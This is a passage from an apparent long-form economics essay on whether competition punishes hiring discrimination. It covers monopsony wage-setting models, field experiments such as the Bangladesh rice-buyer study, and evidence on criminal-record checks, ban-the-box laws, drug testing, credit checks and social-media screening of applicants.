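If competition steadily removed discriminating employers, gaps in callbacks should have shrunk over the decades. Pager cites evidence that labor market discrimination has declined over the long run, which researchers have credited to new laws and more liberal attitudes. But Braun and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which combine the results of many hiring experiments, as evidence that racial and ethnic gaps in callbacks persist in the United States and vary considerably across countries and periods.

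Comparing individual experiments can make discrimination appear to have fallen when it hasn't. According to Kline and colleagues, a 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian and colleagues found that white applicants typically received 36 percent more callbacks than Black applicants in recent American experiments. The figure was 9 percent at the 108 large companies, but these companies contacted an unusually high share of all applicants, which makes the same gap in percentage points a smaller relative difference. A gap of 2 points is about 9 percent of a 23 percent callback rate and 20 percent of a 10 percent rate. Measured in points, the gap was close to the 2.6 that Nunley and colleagues reported in 2015 and the 2.4 that Agan and Starr reported in 2018. Large companies may also discriminate less than small ones, as an experiment in Canada found.

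Persistent gaps are consistent with the evidence that discriminating firms fail more often. In Weber and Zulehner's model, founders differ in their prejudices and do not know at first how much those prejudices will cost them. Some prejudiced firms close, but new ones keep opening. Suppose that 30 percent of new firms discriminate and that firms close at the rates Pager observed, about 7 percent a year for those that discriminate and 3 percent for the rest. If the total number of firms stays constant, the share that discriminates will settle at about 15 percent. Even if discrimination caused all the extra closures, competition would only halve the share of firms that discriminate, and closures would have to continue as new firms opened to keep it there.

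This process has less effect on large companies, which rarely close because they waste a little money. Their owners could still face pressure from buyers who would run them more profitably. But buyers would need to know about the waste, and Kline and colleagues had to send about 1,000 applications to most of these companies to measure it.

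## Employers with power over wages

In most of the examples so far, the warehouse pays the going wage of $30 an hour and can hire as many people as it wants at that wage. An employer with monopsony power has to pay more to attract more workers, and if it cuts pay, only some of its workers leave. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) traces this power to three sources. A market may have few employers, workers may find it slow or difficult to look for another job, or they may value something about their current job, such as a short commute.

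### How a monopsonist sets pay

The labor supply elasticity to the firm, written ε, is the percentage by which a firm's supply of workers falls when it cuts its wage by one percent. Let MRP (short for marginal revenue product) be the value of what one more worker produces in an hour, and let L(w) be the number of people willing to work for the firm at wage w. The economist Wilbur Townsend sets out the simplest case, in which MRP is the same however many people the firm employs. The firm picks the wage that makes its hourly profit as large as possible:

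(MRP − w) × L(w)

A slightly higher wage attracts more workers, each of whom brings in MRP − w, but the firm also has to pay the increase to everyone it already employs. At the most profitable wage, the gain and the cost are equal:

(MRP − w) × L′(w) = L(w)

Here L′(w) is the number of extra workers per extra dollar of pay. Since ε equals w × L′(w) / L(w), the condition becomes:

w = MRP × ε/(1 + ε)

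Suppose an hour's work in the warehouse is worth $37.50. If ε is 4, the firm pays 80 percent of that, or $30. With 100 workers, a one percent raise would cost 30 cents each, or $30 an hour in total. It would attract four more workers, each producing $7.50 an hour more than they are paid, for a gain of the same $30, so the firm has no reason to change its wage. If ε is 2, the firm pays two thirds of $37.50, or $25. In a perfectly competitive labor market, ε is infinite and workers earn the full $37.50.

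### What rejecting workers costs a monopsonist

The warehouse makes $1.5 million a year by paying each of its 100 workers $7.50 an hour less than their work is worth. If the owner rejects everyone with a trait that 10 percent of potential workers share, and ε and MRP are the same for the remaining workers, the most profitable wage is still $30. The firm then employs 90 people and makes $1.35 million, so excluding 10 percent of its pool costs it 10 percent of its rents from labor. Replacing the ten would cost even more, because attracting enough people from the smaller pool would mean paying all 100 workers about $30.80 an hour, which adds $160,000 a year to the wage bill.

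The employer loses $15,000 for each rejected worker, compared with only the $500 cost of finding a replacement in the earlier model of screening. A monopsonist may therefore pay a much larger penalty for rejecting good workers, and cheap detection does little to reduce it. Checking 100 applicants costs $20,000 at $200 each and $400 at $4 each, but rejecting ten of them costs $150,000 in either case. If the owner has to pay everyone the same wage, rejecting people with the trait is worthwhile only if the owner's d is above $7.50 an hour. In the earlier model, with a $4 check, a d of 30 cents an hour was enough.

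The monopsonist also has more money to cover the penalty, but how much more depends on its other costs. If the building and equipment cost $1 million a year, the owner still makes a profit of $350,000 after rejecting the ten workers. If they cost $1.4 million, rejecting the workers turns a profit of $100,000 into a loss of $50,000. A plant that sells into a competitive national market may have little left after such costs, even if it has a lot of power over local wages.

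The $15,000 figure also assumes that no other qualified person would take the job at $30. If qualified unemployed people would take it at that wage, the cost of replacing a rejected worker falls back to $500. A large employer in a town with high unemployment can therefore have power over wages and still reject people at little cost.

### Paying people less instead of rejecting them

A monopsonist that can set each worker's pay separately can act on a prejudice at lower cost. An owner who dislikes employing cannabis users, with a d of $2 an hour, values their work at $35.50 an hour instead of $37.50 and offers them 80 percent of that, or $28.40. If the warehouse employs ten users, about two leave. The firm loses its profit on those two but earns more on the eight who stay, so the policy costs it only about $3,800 a year, while each of the eight loses $3,200. In a competitive labor market,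 all ten would take jobs elsewhere at the going wage.

Employers with no prejudice can profit from other employers' prejudice. Suppose most other firms in the area start screening out cannabis users. The ten users at the warehouse now have fewer other places to work, and their ε falls from 4 to 2. The formula gives a wage of $25 for them and $30 for everyone else, although they all do the same work. About three of the ten leave when their pay falls, but the warehouse makes $12.50 an hour on each one who stays, up from $7.50. Its profit rises by about $24,000 a year, and each remaining user loses $10,000 a year in pay. Unprejudiced firms can profit in the same way in Black's model, because job search is costly.

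Competition among owners does not punish employers for underpaying users. An investor who bought the warehouse would keep the $25 wage, because raising it to $30 would cost $24,000 a year. Only competition for the workers themselves would raise their pay, for example if a new employer offered users $28. Under monopsony, employers gain by underpaying a group but lose by refusing to hire it, since firms that reject users give up workers who would bring in $12.50 an hour.

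An employer can pay people according to their alternatives only if it knows what those alternatives are. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline 2025) describes the core of the theory as a mapping from the distribution of workers' outside options to wages. An employer that knows only the distribution has to offer everyone the same wage. Suppose half of the warehouse's 100 workers have many alternatives, with an ε of 6, and half have few, with an ε of 2. The average is 4, so the most profitable single wage is $30. If the owner could use AI screening to tell the two halves apart, the warehouse would pay $32.14 to workers with many alternatives and $25 to those with few, and its profit would rise by about 12 percent.

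Some workers would gain from this, but workers whom other employers reject would be among those who lose. An employer could buy a $4 report on a widely disliked trait, and could also look for signs that an applicant has been out of work for months or can't move to another town.

Pay scales and union contracts limit what employers can do with such information. In Austria, collective agreements set minimum pay for nearly every job. *Labor Market Tightness and Hiring Outcomes* (Ziegler, 2026) found that when more people applied for a vacancy there, starting wages fell in better-paid jobs but hardly changed in the lowest-paid ones, where employers could not go below the agreed minimum.

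### How much power employers have

Economists estimate ε either directly, from how the number of workers responds to a change in pay, or by measuring how wages vary with the number of people a firm employs and inverting the result. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that the direct ones were much smaller, which implies that employers have more power. Many studies put ε between 2 and 6. A later synthesis, *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), gives a median of around 14 for the inverted estimates and concludes that employers could pay about 12 percent less than workers' output is worth, a smaller gap than the uncorrected direct estimates suggest. By the formula, a 12 percent gap corresponds to an ε of about 7, although Caldwell and colleagues warn that elasticities are difficult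 to infer from such gaps.

The table applies the formula to the warehouse, where an hour's work is worth $37.50.

| ε | Share of output value that workers earn | Hourly wage | Yearly profit lost per rejected worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 percent | $25 | $25,000 |
| 4 | 80 percent | $30 | $15,000 |
| About 7 | 88 percent | $33 | $9,000 |
| 14 | 93 percent | $35 | $5,000 |

Even the most competitive of these figures implies a loss of $5,000 for each rejected worker, ten times the $500 replacement cost in the earlier model. The disagreement over ε therefore affects how much a monopsonist can afford more than whether rejection is expensive.

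Concentration is easier to measure than ε but less informative. In the model in *Labor market power*, the elasticity that a firm faces depends on its share of the local labor market, so the firms with the largest shares take the widest margins. *How Has Labour Market Power Evolved?* (Davalos and Ernst, 2021) cites a study by Azar and colleagues that used online job advertisements to measure concentration in about 8,000 local markets for particular occupations in the United States. The study found that concentration had important effects on advertised wages. But a dominant employer that is more productive than its rivals can take a wide margin and still pay well.

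It is less clear whether employers have more power over the groups that earn less. *Integrated analysis* finds that they have more power over women than over men, possibly because women face greater constraints when they look for work. If ε were 4 for men and 3 for women, for example, men would earn 80 percent of the value of their work and women 75 percent, or about 6 percent less than equally productive men. But Davalos and Ernst, who modeled the American labor market of the 2010s, found that employers had more power over men, so this power could not explain the gender pay gap. It is not yet known how much of the racial wage gap comes from differences in ε.

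Guest workers may be a closer comparison for someone most employers reject, because their visas often tie them to one employer. Davalos and Ernst cite research that found employers' power lowers guest workers' wages in the United States by up to 13 percent.

### Rice buyers in Bangladesh

A field experiment in Bangladesh offers the most direct comparison between prejudiced buyers with and without monopsony power. In *Market Competition and Discrimination*, Siddique, Vlassopoulos and Zenou (2020) studied professional rice buyers in the Rajshahi district. Some are local buyers who travel between villages, buying rice at farmers' doors. A farmer who turns one down doesn't know when the next will come. Others are wholesalers in the city, whose storehouses are next to each other, so a farmer who dislikes one offer can walk to the next. In a survey, wholesalers rated the competition they faced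 at 5.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.2 for local buyers.

The researchers began with a model that assumes Santal farmers will accept less for their rice than farmers from the Bengali majority, because the Santals, an ethnic minority, have long faced discrimination. The model predicts that a local buyer, who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the lowest price the farmer will accept, will pay Santals less. It also predicts that in the city, two unprejudiced wholesalers are enough to bid the price up to what the rice is worth to them, whoever grew it.

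In April 2018, Siddique and colleagues tested this by holding a competition for the best rice. The prize was 2,000 taka (about $25), roughly 30 percent of a farmer's monthly income. They collected samples from 30 farmers. Each of 81 local buyers and 31 wholesalers rated every sample's quality from 0 to 10 and quoted a price per kilogram, producing 3,360 assessments. The researchers randomly labeled each sample with a Bengali or a Santal name and changed the names from buyer to buyer, so the same rice sometimes appeared to come from a Santal farmer and sometimes from a Bengali one.

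Neither kind of buyer thought that Santals grew worse rice. The average quality rating was 6.67 with a Santal name and 6.69 with a Bengali one. But local buyers quoted 2.7 percent less for rice with a Santal name, an average of 36.43 taka compared with 37.44. Wholesalers quoted both groups higher prices than local buyers did, averaging 39.53 taka with a Santal name and 39.25 with a Bengali one. That small difference in the Santals' favor could easily be due to chance.

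Wholesalers might have treated Santals equally because they were less prejudiced. To check, the researchers ran a second experiment in August 2019 with 51 local buyers and 30 wholesalers from the same population. Each participant divided 100 taka between a Santal farmer and a Bengali farmer and could keep none of it. Local buyers gave the Santal farmer 36 percent on average and wholesalers gave 42 percent. Both shares were reliably below half, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. The two groups also gave similar answers to questions such as whether they would eat food that a member of an ethnic minority offered them. The published version, *Market competition and discrimination* (2023), concludes that both groups were prejudiced.

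Because the researchers assigned names at random, ethnicity very likely caused the price gap among local buyers. Competition is a less certain explanation for the lack of a gap among wholesalers, because the researchers could not randomly assign buyers to markets. Wholesalers were better educated and richer, and fewer of them did business with minority farmers. With only 81 people, the second experiment could also have missed a modest difference in prejudice. Buyers did not have to honor the prices they quoted, although their quotes closely followed the retail prices of the different rice varieties.

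The result also supports a theory other than Becker's. In Becker's model, discrimination lowers an employer's profit, but Siddique and colleagues point out that it can raise a rice buyer's profit. Their model gives the same prices even if no buyer dislikes Santals, provided that Santals will accept less. Prejudice or unfamiliarity also seems to have played a part, because among local buyers the gap was wider for those who did little business with minority farmers. If buyers had learned from experience how little Santals would accept, we would expect the gap to be narrower for those buyers.

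The experiment is good evidence that competition for workers can protect their pay even when employers are prejudiced, but it is much weaker evidence about rejection. The buyers had to quote a price for every sample and could not refuse to deal with Santals. In the model, prejudiced wholesalers would stop buying from Santals at the competitive price and leave them to unprejudiced rivals, which is Arrow's combination of equal pay and segregation. Buying rice also differs from hiring because a buyer can inspect the rice before paying for it and never has to work beside the farmer. The farmers' names revealed their ethnicity, so buyers did not have to uncover a hidden trait.

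Competition does not always equalize prices either. Siddique and colleagues cite a study of commercial sex in Singapore in which price discrimination persisted despite competition. However, two studies of online markets found that racial price differences were more likely where competition was weaker.

### When workers are scarce

If employers lose little by rejecting applicants only when others are waiting for the job, we should expect less discrimination where workers are hard to find. Baert, Cockx and colleagues (2015) tested this in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in *Is There Less Discrimination in Occupations Where Recruitment Is Difficult?* They sent pairs of applications from fictitious school-leavers, one with a Flemish name and one with a Turkish name, to 376 vacancies. In occupations where employers struggled to fill jobs, both groups received positive replies 17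 percent of the time. In other occupations, the rate was 21 percent for Flemish names and 10 percent for Turkish ones.

The contrast is striking, but it is based on few replies. In occupations that were easier to fill, 22 employers replied positively only to the Flemish applicant, and one did so only to the Turkish applicant. Occupations also differ in other ways, although the result held when Baert and colleagues controlled for education and customer contact.

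In *Does Labor Market Tightness Affect Ethnic Discrimination in Hiring?*, Carlsson, Fumarco and Rooth (2018) noticed that Flemish applicants in the Belgian results did slightly worse where workers were scarce, when they too should have done better. They combined three Swedish experiments from 2005 to 2007, covering more than 6,000 job advertisements in total, and compared applicants with Swedish and Middle Eastern names. They measured scarcity by the number of vacancies per unemployed person and, as a check, by how often employers contacted women with Swedish names. They concluded that discrimination increased when workers were scarce.

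Their explanation is statistical discrimination. When jobs are plentiful, an employer may suspect that anyone still looking for one is a weak candidate, especially if the applicant belongs to a minority. That employer would then have less reason to trust minority applicants in a boom, even though replacements are harder to find.

In *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, Lippens (2025) disputes this reading of the Swedish data. Employers who prefer Swedish women to men with Middle Eastern names will contact many of the women and few of the men, which makes discrimination look highest where women do well. Lippens reports that the measure based on vacancies instead gave weak evidence of less discrimination when workers were scarce.

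Lippens also reanalyzed 283 correspondence experiments, covering about 1.4 million applications, to see whether discrimination rises with unemployment. Across all groups and countries, it did, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The pattern was much clearer for racial and ethnic minorities in Western Europe. Their chance of a positive reply, relative to the majority's, fell by about 7 percent for each percentage point by which unemployment exceeded its full-employment level. If minority applicants would otherwise get 80 replies for every 100 that majority applicants get, one extra point of unemployment would reduce that to about 74. Lippens found no such pattern for racial minorities in North America.

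The North American result fits the theory poorly, because rejecting a good worker should cost more in a tight labor market there too. This may be because some of the discrimination comes from customers or co-workers. Lippens notes that discrimination of this kind should not vary with unemployment.

These experiments measure only employers' first replies. Ziegler studied whom employers hired, using records of about 1.2 million vacancies that Austrian firms filled between 2002 and 2019. Some firms may attract more applicants because they are better places to work, so Ziegler used mass layoffs at other firms in the same industry and district, which suddenly increased the number of job seekers. With more applicants to choose from, firms with few women became less likely to hire a woman, and firms with few foreigners became less likely to hire a foreigner. The mix of applicants hardly changed,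 which suggests that the employers had become choosier.

A typical increase in applications (one standard deviation) also lowered starting wages by about 3 percent, even though the people hired stayed in their jobs longer. Having more applicants thus let employers pay less and hire more people like those they already employed. We would expect this if more applicants make it less expensive for employers to act on their preferences. It does not prove prejudice, however, since a firm with few women may be looking for skills that more men in its industry have.

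Most of this research concerns traits that a name or a date of birth reveals. A criminal record is closer to a hidden trait, and Lippens found no reliable link between unemployment and discrimination against applicants who had one. But Lippens had only 63 estimates and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

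## What earlier cheap background checks did to hiring

Until the 1990s, most American employers could not easily look up an applicant's criminal record. Cheap computer storage and the internet changed that, and over the same decades employers adopted drug tests, credit reports and personality tests. Some states later restricted these tools. These changes are the closest historical tests of what happens when it becomes easier or harder to learn about applicants. This information lets an employer reject people who have a trait, but it can also stop the employer from using race to guess who has it.

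Strahilevitz wanted employers to have more information because he expected it to reduce that guessing. Suppose an employer refuses to interview anyone who seems to have more than a 10 percent chance of having a felony conviction. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr 2016) cites an estimate that 25 percent of Black Americans have such a conviction, compared with 6 percent of other Americans. An employer who knows only these averages rejects all of its Black applicants, including the 75 percent who have no conviction. If the employer can look up records, it rejects only the 25 percent who have one. But if it had been interviewing everyone, looking up records would only add rejections. Whether more information helps a group therefore depends on how much employers were guessing before.

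### Criminal records go online

Between 1997 and 2004, sixteen states put the records of released prisoners on public websites. Before that, employers relied mainly on couriers to search the files at local courthouses. *Effect of Employer Access to Criminal History Data* (Finlay 2009) used this change to study what happened to workers when their records became easy to find. The data came from a national survey that followed young people and asked whether they had been in prison, so Finlay knew who had a record even when employers did not.

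Former prisoners' wages were 8.7 percent lower after their states put records online. Where records were not online, Finlay found no measurable wage penalty for having been in prison. Former prisoners were also 5 percentage points less likely to have a job once records were online, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Former prisoners seem to have earned the usual wage as long as employers did not find out they had been in prison.

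People without prison records from groups with high incarceration rates should have gained, because they could now show that they had no record. Finlay's estimates suggested that they did, but were not statistically significant. According to Agan and Starr, a 2014 study by Finlay did find better employment for Black people without records, but the overall effect on young Black men still appeared to be negative.

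The timing of the websites makes this a fairly good natural experiment. Seven of the eight states that explained their decision in a survey had acted under existing law, and technical problems seem to have held states back more than politics did. But the young people studied were all at the start of their careers, and only about 4 percent had been in prison. The wage result also appears only when Finlay follows the same individuals over time.

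Other researchers have found that employers who check records are more likely to hire Black men. That fits Strahilevitz's argument, but employers choose whether to check, and those who do may attract different applicants.

### Removing the question

"Ban-the-box" laws again made criminal records harder to see by barring employers from asking about convictions on the application form, usually until after an interview or a conditional job offer. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect there in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction.

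Agan and Starr found that employers that asked about convictions were 63 percent more likely to call applicants who had none. Before laws banned the question, white applicants to these employers received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the difference was 43 percent. Agan and Starr accounted for other changes over the same period by comparing these employers with others that had never asked.

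The companies seem to have used race to guess who had a criminal record. Other possible signs of a prison sentence, such as a year without work or a high-school equivalency certificate, made no significant difference to callbacks. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated the racial difference in conviction rates. If so, they were passing over good applicants by mistake, and a better-informed rival could have profited by hiring them.

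*The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) looked for the same effect in actual employment, using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of workers, for 2004 to 2014. After a ban, Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. The drop was larger when national unemployment was high and smaller where Black people made up more of the population. We would expect this pattern if exclusion costs restrain employers.

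Later studies cast doubt on the job losses. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found a similar fall in the same survey up to 2014, but a small and statistically insignificant rise from 2014 to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers. The earlier fall came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. These laws appeared to reduce Black men's employment by about 10 points, which Kaestner and Wang reasonably call implausible, since only around 2 percent of the men in the sample held such jobs. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws. They still found the fall in the Current Population Survey, but found no significant effect in the much larger American Community Survey.

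The evidence on callbacks is stronger, because Agan and Starr assigned the names and convictions themselves. But a lost callback does not always mean a lost job. Many of the laws covered only public employers, and some private employers ignored them. Kaestner and Wang cite a study of Minneapolis and St. Paul which found that 21 percent of businesses still asked about criminal records on their forms.

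### Did hiding records help people who had them?

The laws did not clearly help people with records either. Rose found no effect on their employment in Seattle. Jackson and Zhao, in *The Effect of Changing Employers' Access to Criminal Histories*, linked criminal records to wage records in Massachusetts, where a reform removed the question and also limited what employers could look up. Kaestner and Wang report that employment among people with records fell by 2 or 3 percentage points there, but they add that the comparison group may have been on a different employment trend before the reform. Craigie, by contrast, found that bans raised young adults with convictions' chance of holding a public-sector job by about 4 percentage points.

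Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, examined nearly 23,000 background checks on people who had received conditional job offers from one employer, the University of Texas Medical Branch. In September 2014 it stopped asking applicants about their criminal records and limited the reasons for which it could withdraw an offer. People with records made up about the same share of conditional offers after the change as before, and they were no more likely than before to pass the final check.

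The managers do not seem to have broken the rule by asking anyway, since the offenses that became less common among people receiving offers were not the ones the employer had most disliked when it could see them. Weiss and colleagues suggest that managers relied more on other qualities, such as personality, that are correlated with certain offenses. But the employer applied the policy to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group.

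A rule that delays a background check until after the interview makes it more expensive to reject an applicant who fails the check, because the employer has already paid for the interview. This gives employers a reason to guess beforehand which applicants would fail, as the companies in Agan and Starr's experiment appear to have done.

### Drug tests

Drug testing spread faster than any other check. The share of American workplaces with at least 50 employees that tested for drugs rose from 16 percent in 1988 to 48 percent in 1993. In *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, Wozniak (2014) found that testing helped Black applicants, though many people had expected it to hurt them. Wozniak compared fourteen states that passed laws encouraging employers to test, seven that restricted testing, and the rest, which did neither.

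After a state encouraged drug testing, the share of less-educated Black men working in industries that test heavily, such as manufacturing and transportation, rose by about a tenth compared with states that had not. Their wages rose by about 3 percent, mostly because they moved into larger firms and better-paying industries. In states that restricted testing, Black workers fared worse in these industries. White women's employment in these industries fell in the states that encouraged testing, which suggests that employers had been hiring white women in place of Black men they suspected of using drugs.

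That suspicion had little basis. In national surveys from 1990 to 2006, 12 percent of Black respondents and 13 percent of white respondents reported using drugs in the past month. Yet in a 1989 survey, 95 percent of respondents described the typical drug user as Black. Wozniak cannot tell whether employers held this false belief or found it harder to judge individual Black applicants. If they held the belief, competition had failed to correct a costly mistake before drug testing did.

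The same tests kept some drug users out of jobs. Before testing spread, users and non-users were about equally likely to work in the industries that later tested most. By the early 1990s, non-users were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to work there. These figures are less reliable than those on race, because they depend on people admitting to drug use and on broad regional comparisons. Wozniak also could not observe which employers tested.

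### Credit reports and personality tests

The effects of state bans on employers' use of credit reports also differed by group. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans reduced Black job-seekers' chances of finding a job by 3 percentage points, even though Black Americans have lower credit scores on average, and made Black new hires 4 points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. *Deleting a Signal* explains that employers get less precise information from interviews about Black applicants than about white ones, so losing credit reports leaves a larger gap in what employers know about Black applicants.

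*No More Credit Score* (Shoag 2016) found that bans on employer credit checks raised employment among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores. A Cato Institute summary of this research puts the gains in neighborhoods with average scores below 620 and reports relative losses in those between 630 and 650. Employers also began to ask for more education and experience, according to an analysis of 74 million job advertisements. Bartik and Nelson found that Black workers did relatively worse after the bans.

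Together, these studies suggest that credit checks kept people with very bad credit out of work and helped some Black applicants whose reports were better than employers would have guessed. But the evidence on low scores comes from data on neighborhoods, where residents' scores vary widely.

It is less clear whether a credit report predicts how well someone will work. The Cato Institute's *No More Credit Score* cites earlier research that found no relationship between low credit scores and job performance. But the rise in involuntary job losses after the bans suggests that the reports helped employers choose, at least among Black applicants. Employers might also have been quicker to dismiss Black workers whom they trusted less.

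There is clearer evidence that a personality test improved hiring choices. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a retail chain whose 1,363 stores replaced informal hiring with a test over a year. Workers hired with the test stayed at least 10 percent longer. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the share of minority workers among new hires did not measurably change. The most likely explanation is that managers' informal judgments already reflected the average difference between groups that the test measured. If so, the test helped managers choose better within each group without changing how they ranked the groups. It neither corrected a prejudice against minority applicants, as drug tests seem to have done, nor created a new barrier for them.

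### Who hired the people whom others rejected

If competition worked quickly, tolerant firms would have hired the people these checks excluded and paid them the usual wage. Many firms were tolerant. In a 2001 survey that Finlay cites, just over 60 percent of employers said they probably or definitely would not hire someone with a criminal record, so nearly 40 percent might have. Kaestner and Wang cite a 2023 study by Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman in which 40 to 60 percent of employers seemed willing to hire such applicants.

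In Becker's model, that many employers should easily have enough jobs for a small group, so the group's wage should not fall. But Finlay found that it fell by 8.7 percent. At an hourly wage of $30, a firm would save $2.61 an hour, or about $5,200 a year for each such worker it hired full time. Competition among firms apparently did not eliminate this saving in the years Finlay studied.

One reason may be that people with records are not a small group in the markets where they look for work. Kaestner and Wang cite an estimate that 46 percent of unemployed men have a conviction by the age of 35. Employers willing to hire people with records may also be hard to find, as in Black's search model, which would let those employers pay less. Some employers may also expect less from such workers or fear lawsuits. American courts can hold an employer responsible for harm an employee causes if the employer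 did not take reasonable care in hiring. In a 2004 survey, 3 percent of personnel managers said their firms had faced such an accusation in the past three years.

Drug users also found other employers, but probably on worse terms. Overall employment did not change for any of the demographic groups Wozniak studied, so testing seems to have moved people between employers more than it put them out of work. The firms that tested were larger, paid better, and were more likely to offer health insurance and pensions. A user who moved from one of these firms to a small firm that did not test would usually have lost some pay or benefits.

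The bans on employer credit checks also provide indirect evidence that competition had not ended the exclusion of applicants with bad credit. Employment in low-score neighborhoods rose after the bans, with the largest gains in better-paying jobs and in government. If tolerant employers had already hired everyone with bad credit, the bans would have had little effect. The gains in government jobs are weaker evidence, however, because government employers do not compete for customers.

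### How people with records perform

The $5,200 saving is a bargain only if people with records work as well as others. Weiss and colleagues note evidence that employers' fears about this may be exaggerated. *Criminal Background and Job Performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) found that sales and customer-service workers with records stayed longer and were less likely to quit, although those in sales were more likely to leave because of misconduct. *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (Lundquist, Pager and Strader, 2018) found that people who joined the American military despite a felony record were no more likely than other recruits to be discharged for poor performance or other bad reasons, and were promoted faster.

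These results describe people whom an employer chose to hire despite their records. The military examined such recruits individually before accepting them, so they may have been better than the average person with a felony conviction. The studies show that a rule rejecting everyone with a record excludes good workers, but not that an employer could hire people with records at random without loss.

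A firm willing to hire people with criminal records might have to spend money on choosing carefully, which would use up part of what it saves on wages. Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman found that more businesses would accept workers with records if a staffing platform insured them against crime or gave them a review of the worker's past performance. A business that simply disliked such workers would have little interest in either offer, so some of the reluctance must come from uncertainty.

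### From criminal records to private conduct

A convicted thief's record might predict a loss, so a rival of the employer who rejects the thief has to decide whether hiring that person is worth the risk. A rival takes no such risk in hiring someone a warehouse owner rejected over a political post, if the post has no bearing on the work. Tolerant firms should therefore be quicker to hire people whom others reject for private conduct than they were to hire people with records. But they may also gain less by doing so, since people with a rare opinion may still earn the going wage.

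The benefit of better information also depends on whether employers were already guessing who had the trait. Few employers try to guess which applicants belong to a small religious sect, so a cheap report on religion would mainly add rejections. But an owner who dislikes cannabis users may already avoid young men with a certain look, and a report could help the ones who don't use it, just as drug tests helped Black men. It would do so only by shifting the rejections to users, whose weekend habits may not affect their work.

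Drug testing is the closest of these precedents, because a test can detect weekend drug use, legal or illegal, that has no effect on work. Testing became a normal condition of employment at large firms within about five years, and Wozniak's data show no sign that competition forced those firms to abandon it over the next decade.

Cheap checks can also put pressure on employers who don't want to use them. Finlay suggests that online records may have increased concern about negligent hiring, because a cheap search is easier to regard as part of reasonable care. By 2004, 68 percent of personnel managers in a national survey said they always checked criminal records. An employer who was willing to hire without a check in 1990 might have felt unable to by then.

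## Experiments on applicants' online lives

Unlike a court record or a drug test, which reveals one particular thing about an applicant, a social media search turns up whatever the person has posted, much of it unrelated to work. To test whether employers act on this information, researchers have invented applicants, given them online profiles, and applied for real jobs in their names. The résumés match and the applicants differ only in their profiles, so an employer can react to the difference only after finding it online.

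### A Muslim and a Christian with the same résumé

For *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* (2016), Acquisti and Fong sent one job application to each of 4,183 private American employers in 2013. The applicant was always a man with a master's degree in information systems. Depending on the name he used, his Facebook profile showed that he was Muslim, Christian, gay or straight. Acquisti and Fong invented surnames so that a search would bring up only the right profile, and checked beforehand that the names alone did not suggest a religion or sexual orientation. All four profiles had the same photograph and listed interests taken from real Facebook users' pages.

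Facebook does not reveal who visits a profile, so Acquisti and Fong used Google and LinkedIn statistics to estimate how many employers searched for the applicants online. They estimated that at least 10 percent did, and probably about 29 percent.

Employers invited the gay and straight applicants to interviews at almost the same rate, 10.7 and 10.6 percent. Nationally, they invited the Christian 12.6 percent of the time and the Muslim 11.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in the ten states that voted most heavily Republican in 2012, the rates were 17.3 percent for the Christian and 2.3 percent for the Muslim. In the ten most Democratic states, they were 11.6 and 11.7 percent. The contrast between Republican and Democratic counties was similar.

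The figures for Republican states come from very few replies: nine invitations from 52 applications for the Christian, and one from 44 for the Muslim. Acquisti and Fong calculated that if only 30 percent of employers searched, those who did would have had to invite about 52 percent of Christians and 2 percent of Muslims to produce this gap. Such extreme behavior is possible, but more likely, employers in these states searched more often than average or chance exaggerated the gap. The states also differ in many ways besides politics, although the result held up when Acquisti and Fong compared counties within the same state.

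Both dislike and favoritism seem to have contributed. The gay and straight profiles, which did not mention religion, provide a benchmark. The Muslim applicant did significantly worse than these two in Republican states, and the Christian applicant did significantly better than them in Republican counties. If Goldberg's model is right, competition may more easily remove discrimination that comes from disliking Muslims than discrimination from favoring Christians.

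### One click in France, one photograph in Belgium

In *Can Social Media Lead to Labor Market Discrimination?*, Manant, Pajak and Soulié (2017) applied for accounting jobs around Paris in 2012 and 2013 as two applicants with French names. One applicant's Facebook profile said he came from Marrakech and spoke Moroccan Arabic, while the other's said he came from a French town and spoke Italian. Over the first six months, employers called the Moroccan applicant 13.4 percent of the time and the other 21.3 percent, so the Moroccan applicant received 37 percent fewer calls.

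This gap is surprisingly large. Manant and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which accountants with Arabic names on their résumés received 35 to 40 percent fewer calls in the same region. Every employer who reads a résumé sees the name, but only those who search see the profile. For the gap to be equally large, either nearly all employers searched or those who did reacted much more strongly to the profile than employers did to the names.

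In December 2012, Facebook changed its layout. The applicant's home town stayed on the front page, but a recruiter now had to click a second tab and scroll down to find the languages. By then Manant and colleagues were using a second pair of applicants. Before the change, employers had called the French applicant in this pair 16.0 percent of the time and the Moroccan 7.1 percent. Afterward the rates were 8.3 percent for the French applicant and 13.0 percent for the Moroccan, a difference that could be due to chance.

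Manant and colleagues conclude that recruiters look only at what is easy to see. If so, discrimination can be prevented even when finding the information takes only a few seconds of extra work, and software that reads every tab would remove that protection. But hiding the languages should have raised the Moroccan applicant's callback rate without lowering the French applicant's, which fell by half. The second pair received only 42 calls in total, so chance or a change in the job market may explain much of the result.

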